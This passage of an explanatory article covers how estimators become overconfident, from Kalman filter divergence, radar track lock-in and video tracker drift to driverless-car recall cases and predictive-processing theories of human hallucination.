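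They then had the robot drive in a circle among five beacons. For the first 3000 steps, the errors appeared to stay within two of the filter's estimated standard deviations. Before step 5000, the map had become inconsistent, meaning that its errors were too large for the estimated uncertainty. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that nobody had noticed this because most published experiments ran for only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the heading that the other measurements can't. A filter can therefore pass a short test even though it is increasingly underestimating its uncertainty.

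Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis later explained the problem by examining what the measurements can determine. In a flat world, the robot and its map can together shift in two directions or rotate without changing any measurement, so three quantities are unobservable. In the linearized filter, only the two shifts remain unobservable, so the filter wrongly gains information about the rotation. They solve this by choosing the points at which the filter computes its slopes so that all three quantities stay unobservable. This addresses the cause, whereas extra process noise would only replace some of the lost uncertainty.

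Linearization has a similar effect outside robot mapping, and a better sensor can make it worse. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) explains that when measurement noise is small, linearization accounts for more of the total error, and the filter's variance omits that part. The real error then shrinks much more slowly than the filter's estimate of it, and later measurements can correct it less. The paper proposes an extra step after each update that reassesses how the gain affected the error and undoes the update if it made the error worse.

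A variance that is already too small also leads to a poor choice of the next gain. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) proves this for measurements that depend on the state through a quadratic curve. It compares a gain computed at the estimate alone with one that also accounts for how the curve's slope varies at points around the estimate. If the slope does vary between those points and the true error variance is at least twice the filter's variance, the second gain gives the smaller error, even if the first is exactly right for the filter's variance.

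### Rounding errors

A filter can also become overconfident, or fail altogether, because a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. A filter that estimates several quantities stores their variances, and how their errors vary together, in a table called the covariance matrix. When some combinations of these quantities have far smaller variances than others, a rounding error that is tiny relative to the large variances can be enormous relative to the small ones.

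Daum and Fitzgerald (1983), in *Decoupled Kalman Filters for Phased Array Radar Tracking*, analysed numerical error in Kalman filters for large radars that track satellites and missiles. In their simplest example, a filter estimates position and speed from a series of position readings, without process noise. The ratio between the largest and smallest variance in the filter's covariance matrix grows roughly as the square of the number of readings, and passes a million by the thousandth. With arithmetic accurate to seven digits, this could leave about one reliable digit in the worst case. The potential numerical error therefore grows as the filter's calculated accuracy improves.

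Daum and Fitzgerald write that this is partly why engineers routinely include some process noise or set a minimum for each variance, but that these measures are often not enough. In the radars they worked on, the ratio could easily reach ten million before either measure took effect.

Most filters nevertheless tolerate rounding errors. Verhaegen and Van Dooren (1986), in *Numerical Aspects of Different Kalman Filter Implementations*, showed that each update normally shrinks the errors left from earlier ones, much as the factor $1-K$ shrinks $e$ above. They also found an exception, which arises because the matrix contains the covariance of any two quantities twice and rounding can make the two copies differ. If the model describes an unstable system, in which small deviations grow, the difference between the copies also grows and the filter may diverge. Cantone and Chirkis warn that over a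 long run such differences can produce negative variances, which are mathematically impossible.

The simplest remedies are to average the two copies after each step or to compute only one of them. In 1963, Potter proposed a more thorough remedy, which is to store a kind of square root of the matrix. A ratio of ten million then becomes about three thousand, though most versions need more computation. Engineers can largely fix rounding errors without learning more about the world, unlike errors caused by a missing force.

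### Too few forecasts in an ensemble

A weather model has too many variables for a computer to store their full covariance matrix. The ensemble Kalman filter instead runs the model a few dozen times or more from slightly different starting points and uses the spread of the results as its variance. Small errors in a weather forecast tend to grow, which raises the predicted variance before each update and gives some protection against divergence. If every step multiplied the errors by 1.1, for example, the gain would settle at $1 - 1/1.1^2$, or about 0.17, even with no process noise. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* notes that divergence sets in when the dynamics can't make up for the variance that the updates remove, and that it occurs in ensemble filters too.

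A small ensemble removes too much variance on average because its sampling errors don't cancel in the update. Suppose the forecast and the reading both have a true error variance of 1, so the correct variance after the update is 0.5. Suppose also that the ensemble estimates the forecast's variance as 0.5 half of the time and 1.5 the other half, which is right on average. The filter then calculates an updated variance of 0.33 in one case and 0.60 in the other, an average of 0.47. But it uses the wrong gain both times, so the true error variance after the update averages 0.54. The filter's estimates are therefore less accurate than they should be, and the variance it calculates for them is too low on average.

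Chance correlations also make the filter overconfident. In an ensemble of 20 forecasts, the temperature in one country and the wind on another continent will usually show some correlation even if they are unrelated. The square of that correlation averages 1/19, so a very accurate temperature reading reduces the filter's estimate of the wind's variance by about 5% on average, even though the reading contains no information about the wind. With 100 forecasts, the reduction would be about 1%. A forecasting system takes in huge numbers of observations, so the ensemble's spread can shrink until further observations hardly change the forecasts, unless someone counteracts the effect, usually by inflating the spread.

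In 2015, Kelly, Majda and Tong described a different kind of failure, called catastrophic divergence. The ensemble's values grow until they exceed the largest number the computer can represent, although the real system stays within fixed limits. They built a simple model in which they proved that this happens, and showed that the filter itself causes it, not rounding. An operator will notice this failure at once. In ordinary divergence, the filter keeps producing smooth, plausible estimates with small error estimates, so an operator may not notice the problem until something independent of the filter contradicts them.

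## How does a tracker stay locked on the wrong object?

The filters in the last section only had to determine how far to trust each reading. A radar tracker also has to determine where each reading came from, because each sweep picks up not just the aircraft being tracked but also other aircraft, birds, rain and the ground, which engineers call clutter. Before correcting its estimate, the tracker has to match observations to objects, a step called data association. Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang (2009), in *The probabilistic data association filter*, describe this step as essential for good performance when there are false measurements.

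The tracker uses its own prediction to decide which observations came from the object. An observation far from the predicted position probably came from something else, so the tracker discards it. This works well while the prediction is good, but when the prediction is bad, the tracker discards the observations that would correct it. A tracker can therefore give contrary readings no weight at all, whereas a filter with a falling gain gives them some weight, but too little.

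### The validation gate

The tracker discards such observations with a validation gate. For a single measured number, the gate accepts a reading $y$ if

$$\frac{(y - x_{\text{pred}})^2}{S} \le \gamma, \qquad S = P_{\text{pred}} + R$$

The numerator is the squared innovation, $S$ is the variance the innovation should have if the filter's model is right, and $\gamma$ is a threshold the engineer chooses. A threshold of 9 admits innovations of up to three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed and the model is correct, the gate rejects about one correct reading in 370. When a sensor measures several quantities together, the gate becomes an ellipse or ellipsoid around the predicted observation.

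Bar-Shalom and colleagues write that a tracker can ignore readings outside the gate if the gate almost always contains the correct reading and the statistical model behind the gate is right. If the filter underestimates its own error, $S$ is too small and the gate is too narrow.

With $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the predicted variance of the filter from the last section settles at 0.105, so $S$ is 1.105. With a threshold of 9, the gate accepts readings within 3.15 of the prediction. If the level jumps by 10, the next reading scores $10^2/1.105$, or about 90, and the gate rejects it. The estimate doesn't move, whereas the same filter without a gate closed half the gap in about 7 readings.

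Each time the filter rejects a reading, it skips the correction step but still runs the prediction step, which adds 0.01 to its variance. The gate therefore widens, but very slowly. The table again leaves out the noise in the readings.

| Readings since the jump | $S$ | Reach of the gate | Score of a reading 10 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 3.15 | 90.5 |
| 101 | 2.105 | 4.35 | 47.5 |
| 501 | 6.105 | 7.41 | 16.4 |
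| 1,002 | 11.115 | 10.00 | 8.997 |

After rejecting about 1,000 correct readings, the filter accepts one. By then its gain has risen to 0.91, so that reading closes nine tenths of the gap. With noise, the wait is usually shorter, because a reading eventually falls close enough to the filter's estimate to pass the gate. In half of all runs, this would happen within about 560 readings.

With $Q = 0$, the gate never widens. After averaging 100 readings, a filter has an $S$ of 1.01, and $S stays at that value as long as the filter rejects every reading. The filter would accept a reading only if its error were about seven standard deviations in the right direction, which normal noise produces about once in 700 billion readings.

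Movement can also make recovery impossible. If the object keeps moving away by 0.1 per step after the jump, it is 110 away after 1,000 steps, while the gate reaches only 10. The distance grows in proportion to time, but the gate grows only with the square root of time. Even without a jump, this filter lags behind any steady motion. If the object moves faster than 0.3 per step, the lag eventually exceeds 3.15 and the gate permanently excludes the object.

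### Coasting and capture

A track is "coasting" when the tracker carries it forward on predictions alone, which is often appropriate, for instance while an aircraft passes behind a hill. Most trackers estimate speed as well as position, so a coasting track continues in its last known direction. Its gate also widens faster than in the example, because any error in the estimated speed adds to the position error at every step.

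A wider gate gives the tracker a better chance of finding the object again, but it also lets in more false readings. In the example, the gate is 3.2 times as wide when it admits the true reading, so it would contain 3.2 times as many false readings. On a plane, a gate that had widened this much in both directions would contain about ten times as many. Designers therefore usually delete a track after a set number of steps without an accepted observation.

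Suppose the true object has jumped to +10, the prediction is still at 0, and a second object is at −2. A reading from the second object scores 3.6, so the gate admits it. The estimate moves toward −2, covering half the distance in about 7 readings. Because the filter is accepting readings again, $S$ stays at 1.105 and the gate stays narrow. Once the estimate reaches −2, readings from the true object are 12 away and score about 130. The filter's computed standard deviation is 0.31, although its actual error is 12.

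This is track lock-in, and it is harder to notice than coasting. When a filter with process noise coasts, its estimated uncertainty grows. A captured filter's estimated uncertainty is low, and the innovations it accepts look normal because the filter has followed the second object and fits that object's readings well. The evidence of the mistake is among the rejected readings, which keep appearing in the same region. Some trackers start new tracks from rejected readings. They will then follow both objects, but may still have the wrong one labelled as the original.

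The error often begins with a sudden turn by the target. Bar-Shalom notes in the lecture slides *Target Tracking and Data Fusion* that when a target manoeuvres, its true measurement can be far from the predicted one, which causes trouble for data association. Assuming a high level of process noise at all times keeps the gate wide enough for turns, but also lets in more clutter during straight flight. Another option is to run several motion models at once.

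### Weighing every candidate

Even when the true reading is inside the gate, false readings may be there too. The standard method in the early 1970s was to take the nearest reading and update the filter as if that reading were certainly correct. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, explain that this makes the filter too "optimistic", because its variance leaves out the chance that the reading came from something else. This overconfidence can make the filter lose the track. One alternative is to start a separate track for every candidate, but the number of tracks grows exponentially once there is more than one false reading per gate on average.

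Their own method, probabilistic data association, uses all the candidates in a single update. For each reading $i$ in the gate, the filter computes the probability $\beta_i$ that it came from the object, which is higher the closer the reading is to the prediction. It also computes $\beta_0$, the probability that none of them did. With $\nu_i$ for the innovation of reading $i$ and $P$ for the predicted variance, the update for a single quantity is

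$$\nu = \sum_{i \ge 1} \beta_i \nu_i, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\nu$$

$$P_{\text{new}} = \beta_0 P + (1-\beta_0)(1-K)P + K^2\Big(\sum_{i \ge 1} \beta_i \nu_i^2 - \nu^2\Big)$$

The last term measures how much the candidates disagree. In the ordinary Kalman filter, the values of the readings never affect the computed variance, but here they do. Suppose the filter from the example has two readings in its gate, one 1.9 above the prediction and one 2 below. A nearest-neighbour filter uses the first, moves up by 0.18, and lowers its variance from 0.105 to 0.095. The probabilistic filter gives the two readings probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.45, moves up by only 0.01, and raises its variance to about 0.13 because the readings conflict.

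Bar-Shalom and Tse compared the two filters in a simulation with two sensors that measured only the direction of a moving target. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100 readings per sensor. They counted a track as lost if the correct reading had been outside at least one sensor's gate for the last 20 steps or more. With an average of 2.25 false readings per gate, the nearest-neighbour filter lost about 40% of its tracks. The probabilistic filter tracked reliably at 2 false readings per gate, and its average errors at 2.25 were only moderately larger than without clutter. With two readings in the gate, it needed 1.4 times as much computation as the standard filter, and with four it needed 1.8 times as much. Bar-Shalom says in his slides that it was the only algorithm that worked in very heavy clutter on Jindalee, an Australian over-the-horizon radar.

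But the method weights only the readings inside the gate. If the gate is empty, $\beta_0$ is 1 and the filter coasts as before. In the example with the jump of 10, it would still wait 1,000 steps. Bar-Shalom and Tse state that their method does not deal with targets that might manoeuvre. They also assume that false readings are scattered at random and independent from one moment to the next. A neighbouring aircraft breaks this assumption by producing a reading in nearly the same place on every sweep. Bar-Shalom and colleagues write that performance then degrades significantly, and that a tracker should compute the probabilities for all the nearby targets jointly. This requires knowing how many targets there are.

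### Templates that absorb the background

A video tracker has to recognize its object by appearance, so its expectation includes what the object looks like as well as where it will be. In the simplest design, the user draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker stores the pixels in the box as a template. In each later frame, it looks for the region that best matches the template.

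As an object turns and the light on it changes, a fixed template gradually stops matching. The tracker can instead replace the template in each frame with the region it has just found, but small errors then accumulate. If the box is half a pixel off, the new template includes a thin strip of background, which the tracker then searches for along with the object. A box 40 pixels wide that slips half a pixel per frame in the same direction will have left the object completely after 80 frames. The match can remain excellent throughout because the tracker compares each frame with a template taken from the previous one.

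Matthews, Ishikawa and Baker analysed this drift in *The Template Update Problem* (2004). Their remedy is to keep the first template permanently. The tracker matches the current template, then aligns the result with the first template, and updates the current template only if the two positions nearly agree. The first frame is valuable because it is the only one in which a person, rather than the tracker, marked the object.

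Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, describe how later designs handled the same choice. Many neural trackers from 2016 onward compared every frame with a fixed template from the first frame. They were fast but struggled to distinguish the target from similar objects nearby. Later trackers updated the template from their own previous output, which helped when the target changed shape or was briefly covered. The best current trackers store several past frames.

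### Errors in a segmentation model's memory

SAM 2 (Segment Anything Model 2), from Meta, is the best-known of these. For each frame, it produces a mask that marks the object's pixels. Its memory holds the first frame, with the mask the user supplied, and the six most recent frames, with masks SAM 2 produced itself. It compares each new frame with all seven and generates three candidate masks. It then predicts how well each candidate overlaps with the true mask and outputs the one with the highest predicted overlap. The new frame and its mask replace the oldest of the six in memory.

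Video usually runs at about 30 frames per second, so the six recent frames cover a fifth of a second. If SAM 2 switches to a similar object nearby, called a distractor, for that long, all six frames show the distractor labelled as the target. Only the first frame still has the right object labelled, and the target may have looked quite different then. SAM 2 also stores frames in which it found nothing, so even a brief occlusion fills the memory with empty masks. Videnović and colleagues explain that if the model then misses the target's return, it stores another empty mask, which makes the next miss more likely.

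They also found that SAM 2 often has the information it needs to avoid the mistake. In the frames before a failure, the distractor already appears in one of the two masks the model proposes but does not use. Their modified version, DAM4SAM, which needs no retraining, therefore treats a large difference between the chosen mask and an alternative as a sign of a distractor. One part of its memory holds three recent frames, mostly sampled five frames apart. The other holds the first frame and up to three more in which it correctly separated the target from a distractor. DAM4SAM stores nothing when the mask is empty.

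The test used 180 videos with many distractors, averaging about 1,500 frames each and selected from a pool of 808. In the table, robustness is the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target, and quality is an overall score that also reflects how exactly it outlines the target. Each version below the first row skips frames with an empty mask.

| Version | Quality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
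| SAM 2.1, unmodified | 0.649 | 0.887 |
| Skips frames with an empty mask | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| Also stores only every fifth frame | 0.667 | 0.914 |
| Adds second memory, filled when tracking seems reliable | 0.672 | 0.932 |
| Adds second memory, filled when a distractor appears | 0.644 | 0.913 |
| DAM4SAM, which requires both conditions | 0.694 | 0.944 |

The full method halves the share of frames in which the tracker fails, from 11.3% to 5.6%. The second-to-last version stores a frame whenever the masks disagree, without checking whether tracking is reliable, and its quality is lower than that of unmodified SAM 2.1. Masks also disagree when the chosen one is wrong, so this version stores some of its worst errors in long-term memory. To prevent this, the full method checks SAM 2's predicted score and whether the mask's size stays steady. A high-scoring mask of steady size could pass both tests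 even if it covers the wrong object.

The tracker also improves on VOTS2024, a benchmark of 144 videos not chosen for their distractors, where robustness rises from 0.790 to 0.864 and quality from 0.661 to 0.711. Remembering more doesn't seem to be enough. SAM2Long, which searches among several possible histories of masks, scored 0.646 on the distractor videos, about the same as unmodified SAM 2.1. SAMURAI, which adds motion prediction, scored 0.680. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025) describes SAMURAI as better suited to crowded scenes with fast-moving objects, where SAM 2 has difficulty.

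### Predictions that caused collisions

Automated cars track other road users and predict where they will go next. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the collisions to software that could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle at a persistent angle to the vehicle towing it. A vehicle's orientation is usually a good guide to where it will go, but the tow truck determined where this pickup went. The second car had the same software, so it made the same mistake. The report doesn't establish how long either car kept its wrong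 prediction while the pickup was visibly moving in another direction.

A Cruise collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 is closer to lock-in. An articulated, two-section bus pulled out in front of a driverless car, and its rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (Cruise, *Why we do AV recalls*). In effect, the software kept predicting the front section's motion while it was hidden, and gave that prediction more weight than the slowing rear section directly ahead.

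A comparable case occurred later in Las Vegas, where a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". When a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could keep confidently predicting that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. At speeds above 40 mph, a robotaxi that had planned its path around that prediction might have too little time to change course.

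Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that its cars correctly stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, some cars wrongly inferred that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way. This was a mistaken inference about intentions rather than a tracking error, but it too overrode a signal the car had already recognized. Waymo reported no collisions and finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the November update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

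### Discarding the history instead

A tracker can also fail by discarding its past observations too easily. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's software records that its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system continued to detect her until the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her, and each change made it ignore her earlier positions when it predicted her path.

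| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
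| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Because the system had discarded its earlier observations, its prediction depended on its expectations for each class of object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. None of these expectations covered a person walking steadily across the road, which the woman's successive positions could have revealed. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

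When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking down until about a second before the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

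A milder case happened in San Francisco on 8 May 2025, when a person on an e-scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch them. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault in which a stationary or barely moving car could stop detecting a person lying right next to it and drive off. A tracker that coasted for longer would have kept the person in its model of the scene, but it would also keep people there after they had walked away.

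## Do strong expectations cause hallucinations in people?

A hallucination is a perception with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Many researchers suspect that strong expectations cause hallucinations, so that a person who expects a sound strongly enough can hear it in silence. This would resemble the fault in the Cruise car, whose software kept predicting the movement of a part of the bus that its sensors couldn't see.

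Hearing voices isn't always a sign of illness. Berdik (2025), in *When People Hear Voices, But Only When They Want To*, cites studies in which 7% to 15% of people occasionally heard voices, and about three quarters of them lived otherwise normal lives. For others, voices are a symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that occurs in schizophrenia and some other illnesses. Comparing voice-hearers with and without such an illness can show which characteristics are linked to hearing voices and which to the illness.

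### The brain as a predictor

In the 19th century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perceiving means inferring what caused the signals from the senses. Predictive processing is the best-known modern version of this idea, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark are among its main advocates. According to the theory, the brain works in levels. In hearing, low levels handle features such as pitch and loudness, while higher levels handle words and their meaning. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the prediction error. The brain then revises its predictions, weighting each error by its precision.

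Even an ideal system of this kind would sometimes hear things that aren't there. Suppose a person expects a tone with 70% probability, or odds of 7 to 3, and the sound that reaches their ears is twice as probable without a tone as with one. Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 6 in favour of a tone, so the person should conclude that a tone was probably present, although the sound alone suggests otherwise. If there was no tone, the conclusion is wrong even though the system worked correctly.

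The strong-prior account holds that people who hallucinate give too much weight to such expectations. Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, draw on work from several laboratories to argue that overly precise priors can produce hallucinations in healthy people, and that people who hallucinate in daily life are more susceptible to these laboratory effects. According to the review *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, a very precise expectation is thought to dominate the sensory input, so the prediction error from the missing sound no longer corrects the expectation.

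### Teaching people to hear a tone

In the 1940s, the psychologist D. G. Ellson found that he could make people hear a tone that wasn't playing by first repeatedly pairing the tone with something they could see. *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) builds on Ellson's method and reports the best-known experiment behind the strong-prior account.

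Participants lay in a brain scanner and listened for a 1000-hertz tone in white noise. The researchers had already measured each person's threshold, which is how loud the tone had to be for them to detect it. A checkerboard appeared on a screen in every trial, across 12 blocks of 30 trials. In the early blocks, a tone at the person's threshold often came with the checkerboard, so participants learned to expect one. In later blocks, the tone was increasingly often fainter or missing. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

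The experiment had four groups. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices every day, and 14 had a similar illness but heard no voices. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and many such people regard themselves as psychics. The last 15 neither heard voices nor had a diagnosis. All four groups reported some absent tones. According to Berdik, the rate was up to 35% among voice-hearers and between 5% and 10% among the others. Voice-hearers were also 25% to 30% more confident in these reports, according to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That’s Teaching Scientists About Perception*. Having an illness made no clear difference to how often people reported absent tones. The groups detected tones at threshold about equally well, and differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that they would normally detect it one time in four.

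To estimate how heavily each person relied on the expectation, Powers and colleagues fitted a model with three levels of belief: whether a tone is present now, how reliably the checkerboard predicts one, and how fast that relationship is changing. A separate parameter, $\nu$, sets the weight of the expectation relative to the sensory evidence. At $\nu = 1$ they count equally, and above 1 the expectation counts for more. A simple weighted average illustrates the effect:

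$$\text{percept} = \frac{\nu \times \text{expectation} + \text{evidence}}{\nu + 1}$$

The gain is then $1/(\nu+1)$. If a person expects a tone with probability 0.7 and the probability based on the sound alone is 0.1, the combined probability is 0.4 at $\nu = 1$ and 0.58 at $\nu = 4$. A tone therefore seems more likely than not at the higher value of $\nu$. In the fitted models, $\nu$ was higher for voice-hearers than for the others, again regardless of illness.

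People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower than the other participants to recognize that the checkerboard was becoming a less reliable sign of a tone. So in this experiment, hearing voices was associated with giving the expectation too much weight, while illness was associated with being slow to revise it. Slow revision is closer to what happens in a diverging filter. With about 15 people per group, it's hard to know how well this distinction would hold elsewhere.

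The brain scans suggest that participants did hear something. Areas that responded to real tones were more active when people reported hearing a tone that wasn't there than when they correctly reported no tone. Surgeons have made patients hear voices by stimulating the same region electrically. Brain activity during conditioned hallucinations did not differ significantly between the groups, so the same areas may be involved in everyone.

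### Rival explanations

These results don't settle the cause, because the gain depends only on how the variance of the expectation compares with that of the sensory evidence. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* likewise argues that, when people hear voices, either overly precise expectations or underweighted sensations can produce the same imbalance. A person with noisy hearing might rely heavily on expectations even if nothing is wrong with those expectations. The voice-hearers in the tone experiment were worse overall at telling whether a tone was present, which also fits this explanation.

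The weak-prior account, which Sterzer, Adams and colleagues reviewed in *The predictive coding account of psychosis* (2018), is nearly the opposite of the strong-prior one. It proposes that when expectations are too weak, ordinary events keep producing prediction errors that seem important. The person may then adopt unusual beliefs to make sense of them, as Goodwin, Kugel and colleagues explain in *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* (2023). Part of the evidence comes from illusions. Most people see the hollow back of a mask as a face bulging toward them, because they have seen so many faces. People with schizophrenia more often see that it's hollow, as if their expectation of a normal face had less influence.

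Results from other illusions are less consistent. In the McGurk illusion, seeing a speaker's lips changes which syllable a person hears, and in the sound-induced flash illusion, two beeps make one flash look like two. Rohe, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, note that some studies have found people with schizophrenia less susceptible to these illusions than other people, while other studies have found them equally or more susceptible. These illusions also depend on how precise each sense is and how readily a person attributes a sight and a sound to one source, so how often someone experiences them doesn't directly measure the strength of their prior expectations.

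Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed a third mechanism, circular inference. In a brain with several levels, predictions travel down and evidence travels up. Each level has to discount the signals it has already sent. If it doesn't, those signals come back looking like new information, and the brain counts them repeatedly. Suppose the odds that a voice is present are 2 to 1 before listening, and the sound is evidence against a voice by a factor of 3. The correct odds are then 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If the brain counts the expectation three times, the odds become 8 to 3, or 73%.

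An expectation that is counted three times looks like a strong prior. But sensory evidence can also be counted more than once, which turns a faint hint into a firm belief. Neither the strong-prior nor the weak-prior account predicts that both can happen at once. In 2017, Jardri, Denève and colleagues fitted a model that allows both to people's confidence judgments. Repeated counting of sensory evidence, rather than of expectations, was stronger in people with schizophrenia and increased with the severity of symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions.

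### Strong at one level and weak at another

Many researchers now reconcile the strong-prior and weak-prior accounts by applying them to different levels of the perceptual hierarchy. In psychosis, priors about simple features, such as the direction of motion, may be too weak, while priors about words and meanings may be too strong. A person could then be less susceptible to a visual illusion and still hear sentences in the noise of a fan. The weak low-level priors might cause the strong high-level ones, if the brain needs firm beliefs to make sense of constant prediction errors.

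This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. A pure tone is about as simple as a sound can be, so under this division the voice-hearers in the checkerboard experiment should have had weak priors, yet their fitted priors were strong. A defender of the theory could reply that the learned link between checkerboard and tone belongs to a higher level. Unless researchers assign the levels before the experiment, defenders could explain away almost any contrary result in this way.

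A single finding can support both descriptions. The ill participants were slow to recognize a changing relationship, and Powers and colleagues write that this may reflect a strong prior that such relationships are fixed, or a weak prior on how much they change. So "strong" and "weak" are well defined only when a researcher states which quantity the prior is about and how the prior enters the calculation.

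### Separating strong expectations from noisy senses

One way to tell an overly precise expectation from an imprecise sense is to vary the two independently. Duhamel, Mihali and Horga (2023), in *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases*, did this with time intervals. Forty people without psychotic illness saw two flashes, then pressed a key when they judged that the same interval had passed. The intervals came from four ranges over 972 trials. People tend to shift their answers toward the average of the range they have been seeing, and the size of the shift shows how much weight they give the expectation.

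The error in judging an interval grows roughly in proportion to its length, so changing the length changes the sensory noise. Changing the width of the range changes how precise the expectation should be. The table gives the weight an ideal observer would put on the expectation, using normal curves in place of the flat ranges. Typical senses have an error of 12% of the interval, the participants' average in a separate test, and noisier senses have an error of 20%. In the last column, the person has typical senses but represents the widest range as 0.55 to 1.17 seconds, the distortion that Duhamel and colleagues simulated.

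| Range of intervals (seconds) | Typical sense | Noisier sense | Widest range represented too narrowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 35% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.7 to 1.1 | 47% | 71% | 47% |
| 0.9 to 1.3 | 57% | 78% | 57% |
| 0.5 to 1.3 | 18% | 38% | 27% |

Noisier senses therefore increase reliance on expectations everywhere, while a misrepresented range increases it only in the last row. People who scored higher on the Cardiff Anomalous Perceptions Scale (CAPS), a questionnaire about unusual perceptions, showed the second pattern. Their scores were unrelated to how finely they could tell intervals apart. This is some of the best evidence that the fault lies in the expectation itself, but it comes from a small group in which about six in ten people scored zero on the questionnaire. In theory, people with a poorer sense of time should also rely more on expectations, but the experiment found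 no significant effect of this kind, so it may have been too small to detect an effect of sensory noise.

In much larger groups of 363 and 782 people, Goodwin and colleagues found that those with more psychotic-like experiences relied less on their expectations, not more. Participants guessed where an unseen coin had fallen into a pond, using five splashes and what they had learned about the thrower's accuracy. The researchers varied the spread of the splashes and the accuracy of the thrower, so the best weight to give the splashes ranged from about 12% to 91%. People with more psychotic-like experiences relied more on the splashes and less on the thrower's record than others did, and their expectations about the thrower also seemed less precise.

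The two studies may measure different things. The questionnaire in the coin study covers unusual thoughts as well as unusual perceptions. Participants could also see the splashes clearly and had to work out where a hidden object was, so the task shows how they combine two clues, not whether an expectation changes what they see. Still, anyone who proposes that a general overweighting of expectations causes psychotic experiences has to explain why more than 1,100 people showed the opposite tendency.

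Rohe and colleagues found weaker evidence in patients. They showed 17 people with schizophrenia and 23 healthy people sequences of one to four flashes with one to four beeps, and asked them to count one or the other. Both groups combined the flashes and beeps when the numbers were close and separated them when the numbers were far apart, in line with Bayesian inference about whether they had a common source. The patients' expectation about the number was somewhat more precise than the healthy group's. But this difference was no longer significant when the researchers corrected for testing eight parameters, or when they included six more patients with a related illness.

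Patients with more severe psychotic symptoms had noisier visual estimates (a correlation of 0.63), which fits better with the explanation that imprecise senses cause hallucinations. With only 17 patients, that correlation is very uncertain. All of them were taking medication and had limited symptoms at the time. If expectations become too strong only while a person is hallucinating, this experiment would have missed the effect.

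### When a strong prior means slow learning

In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) asked which versions of these theories could produce two patterns that many studies have linked to hallucinations: reporting signals more often and being more confident in false reports. They built a model that decides on each trial whether a signal is present, learns from the outcome how often to expect one, and learns how rewarding it is to answer "yes". They then changed one part of the model at a time and looked for the two patterns.

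| Change to the model | More reports of a signal | More confidence in false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes |
| Faster learning | No | Yes |
| Slower learning | No | No |
| Initial bias toward "yes", with slower learning | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from signals than from their absence | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more from rewards than from their absence | No | Yes |
| Learning faster when a signal brings a reward | Yes | Yes |

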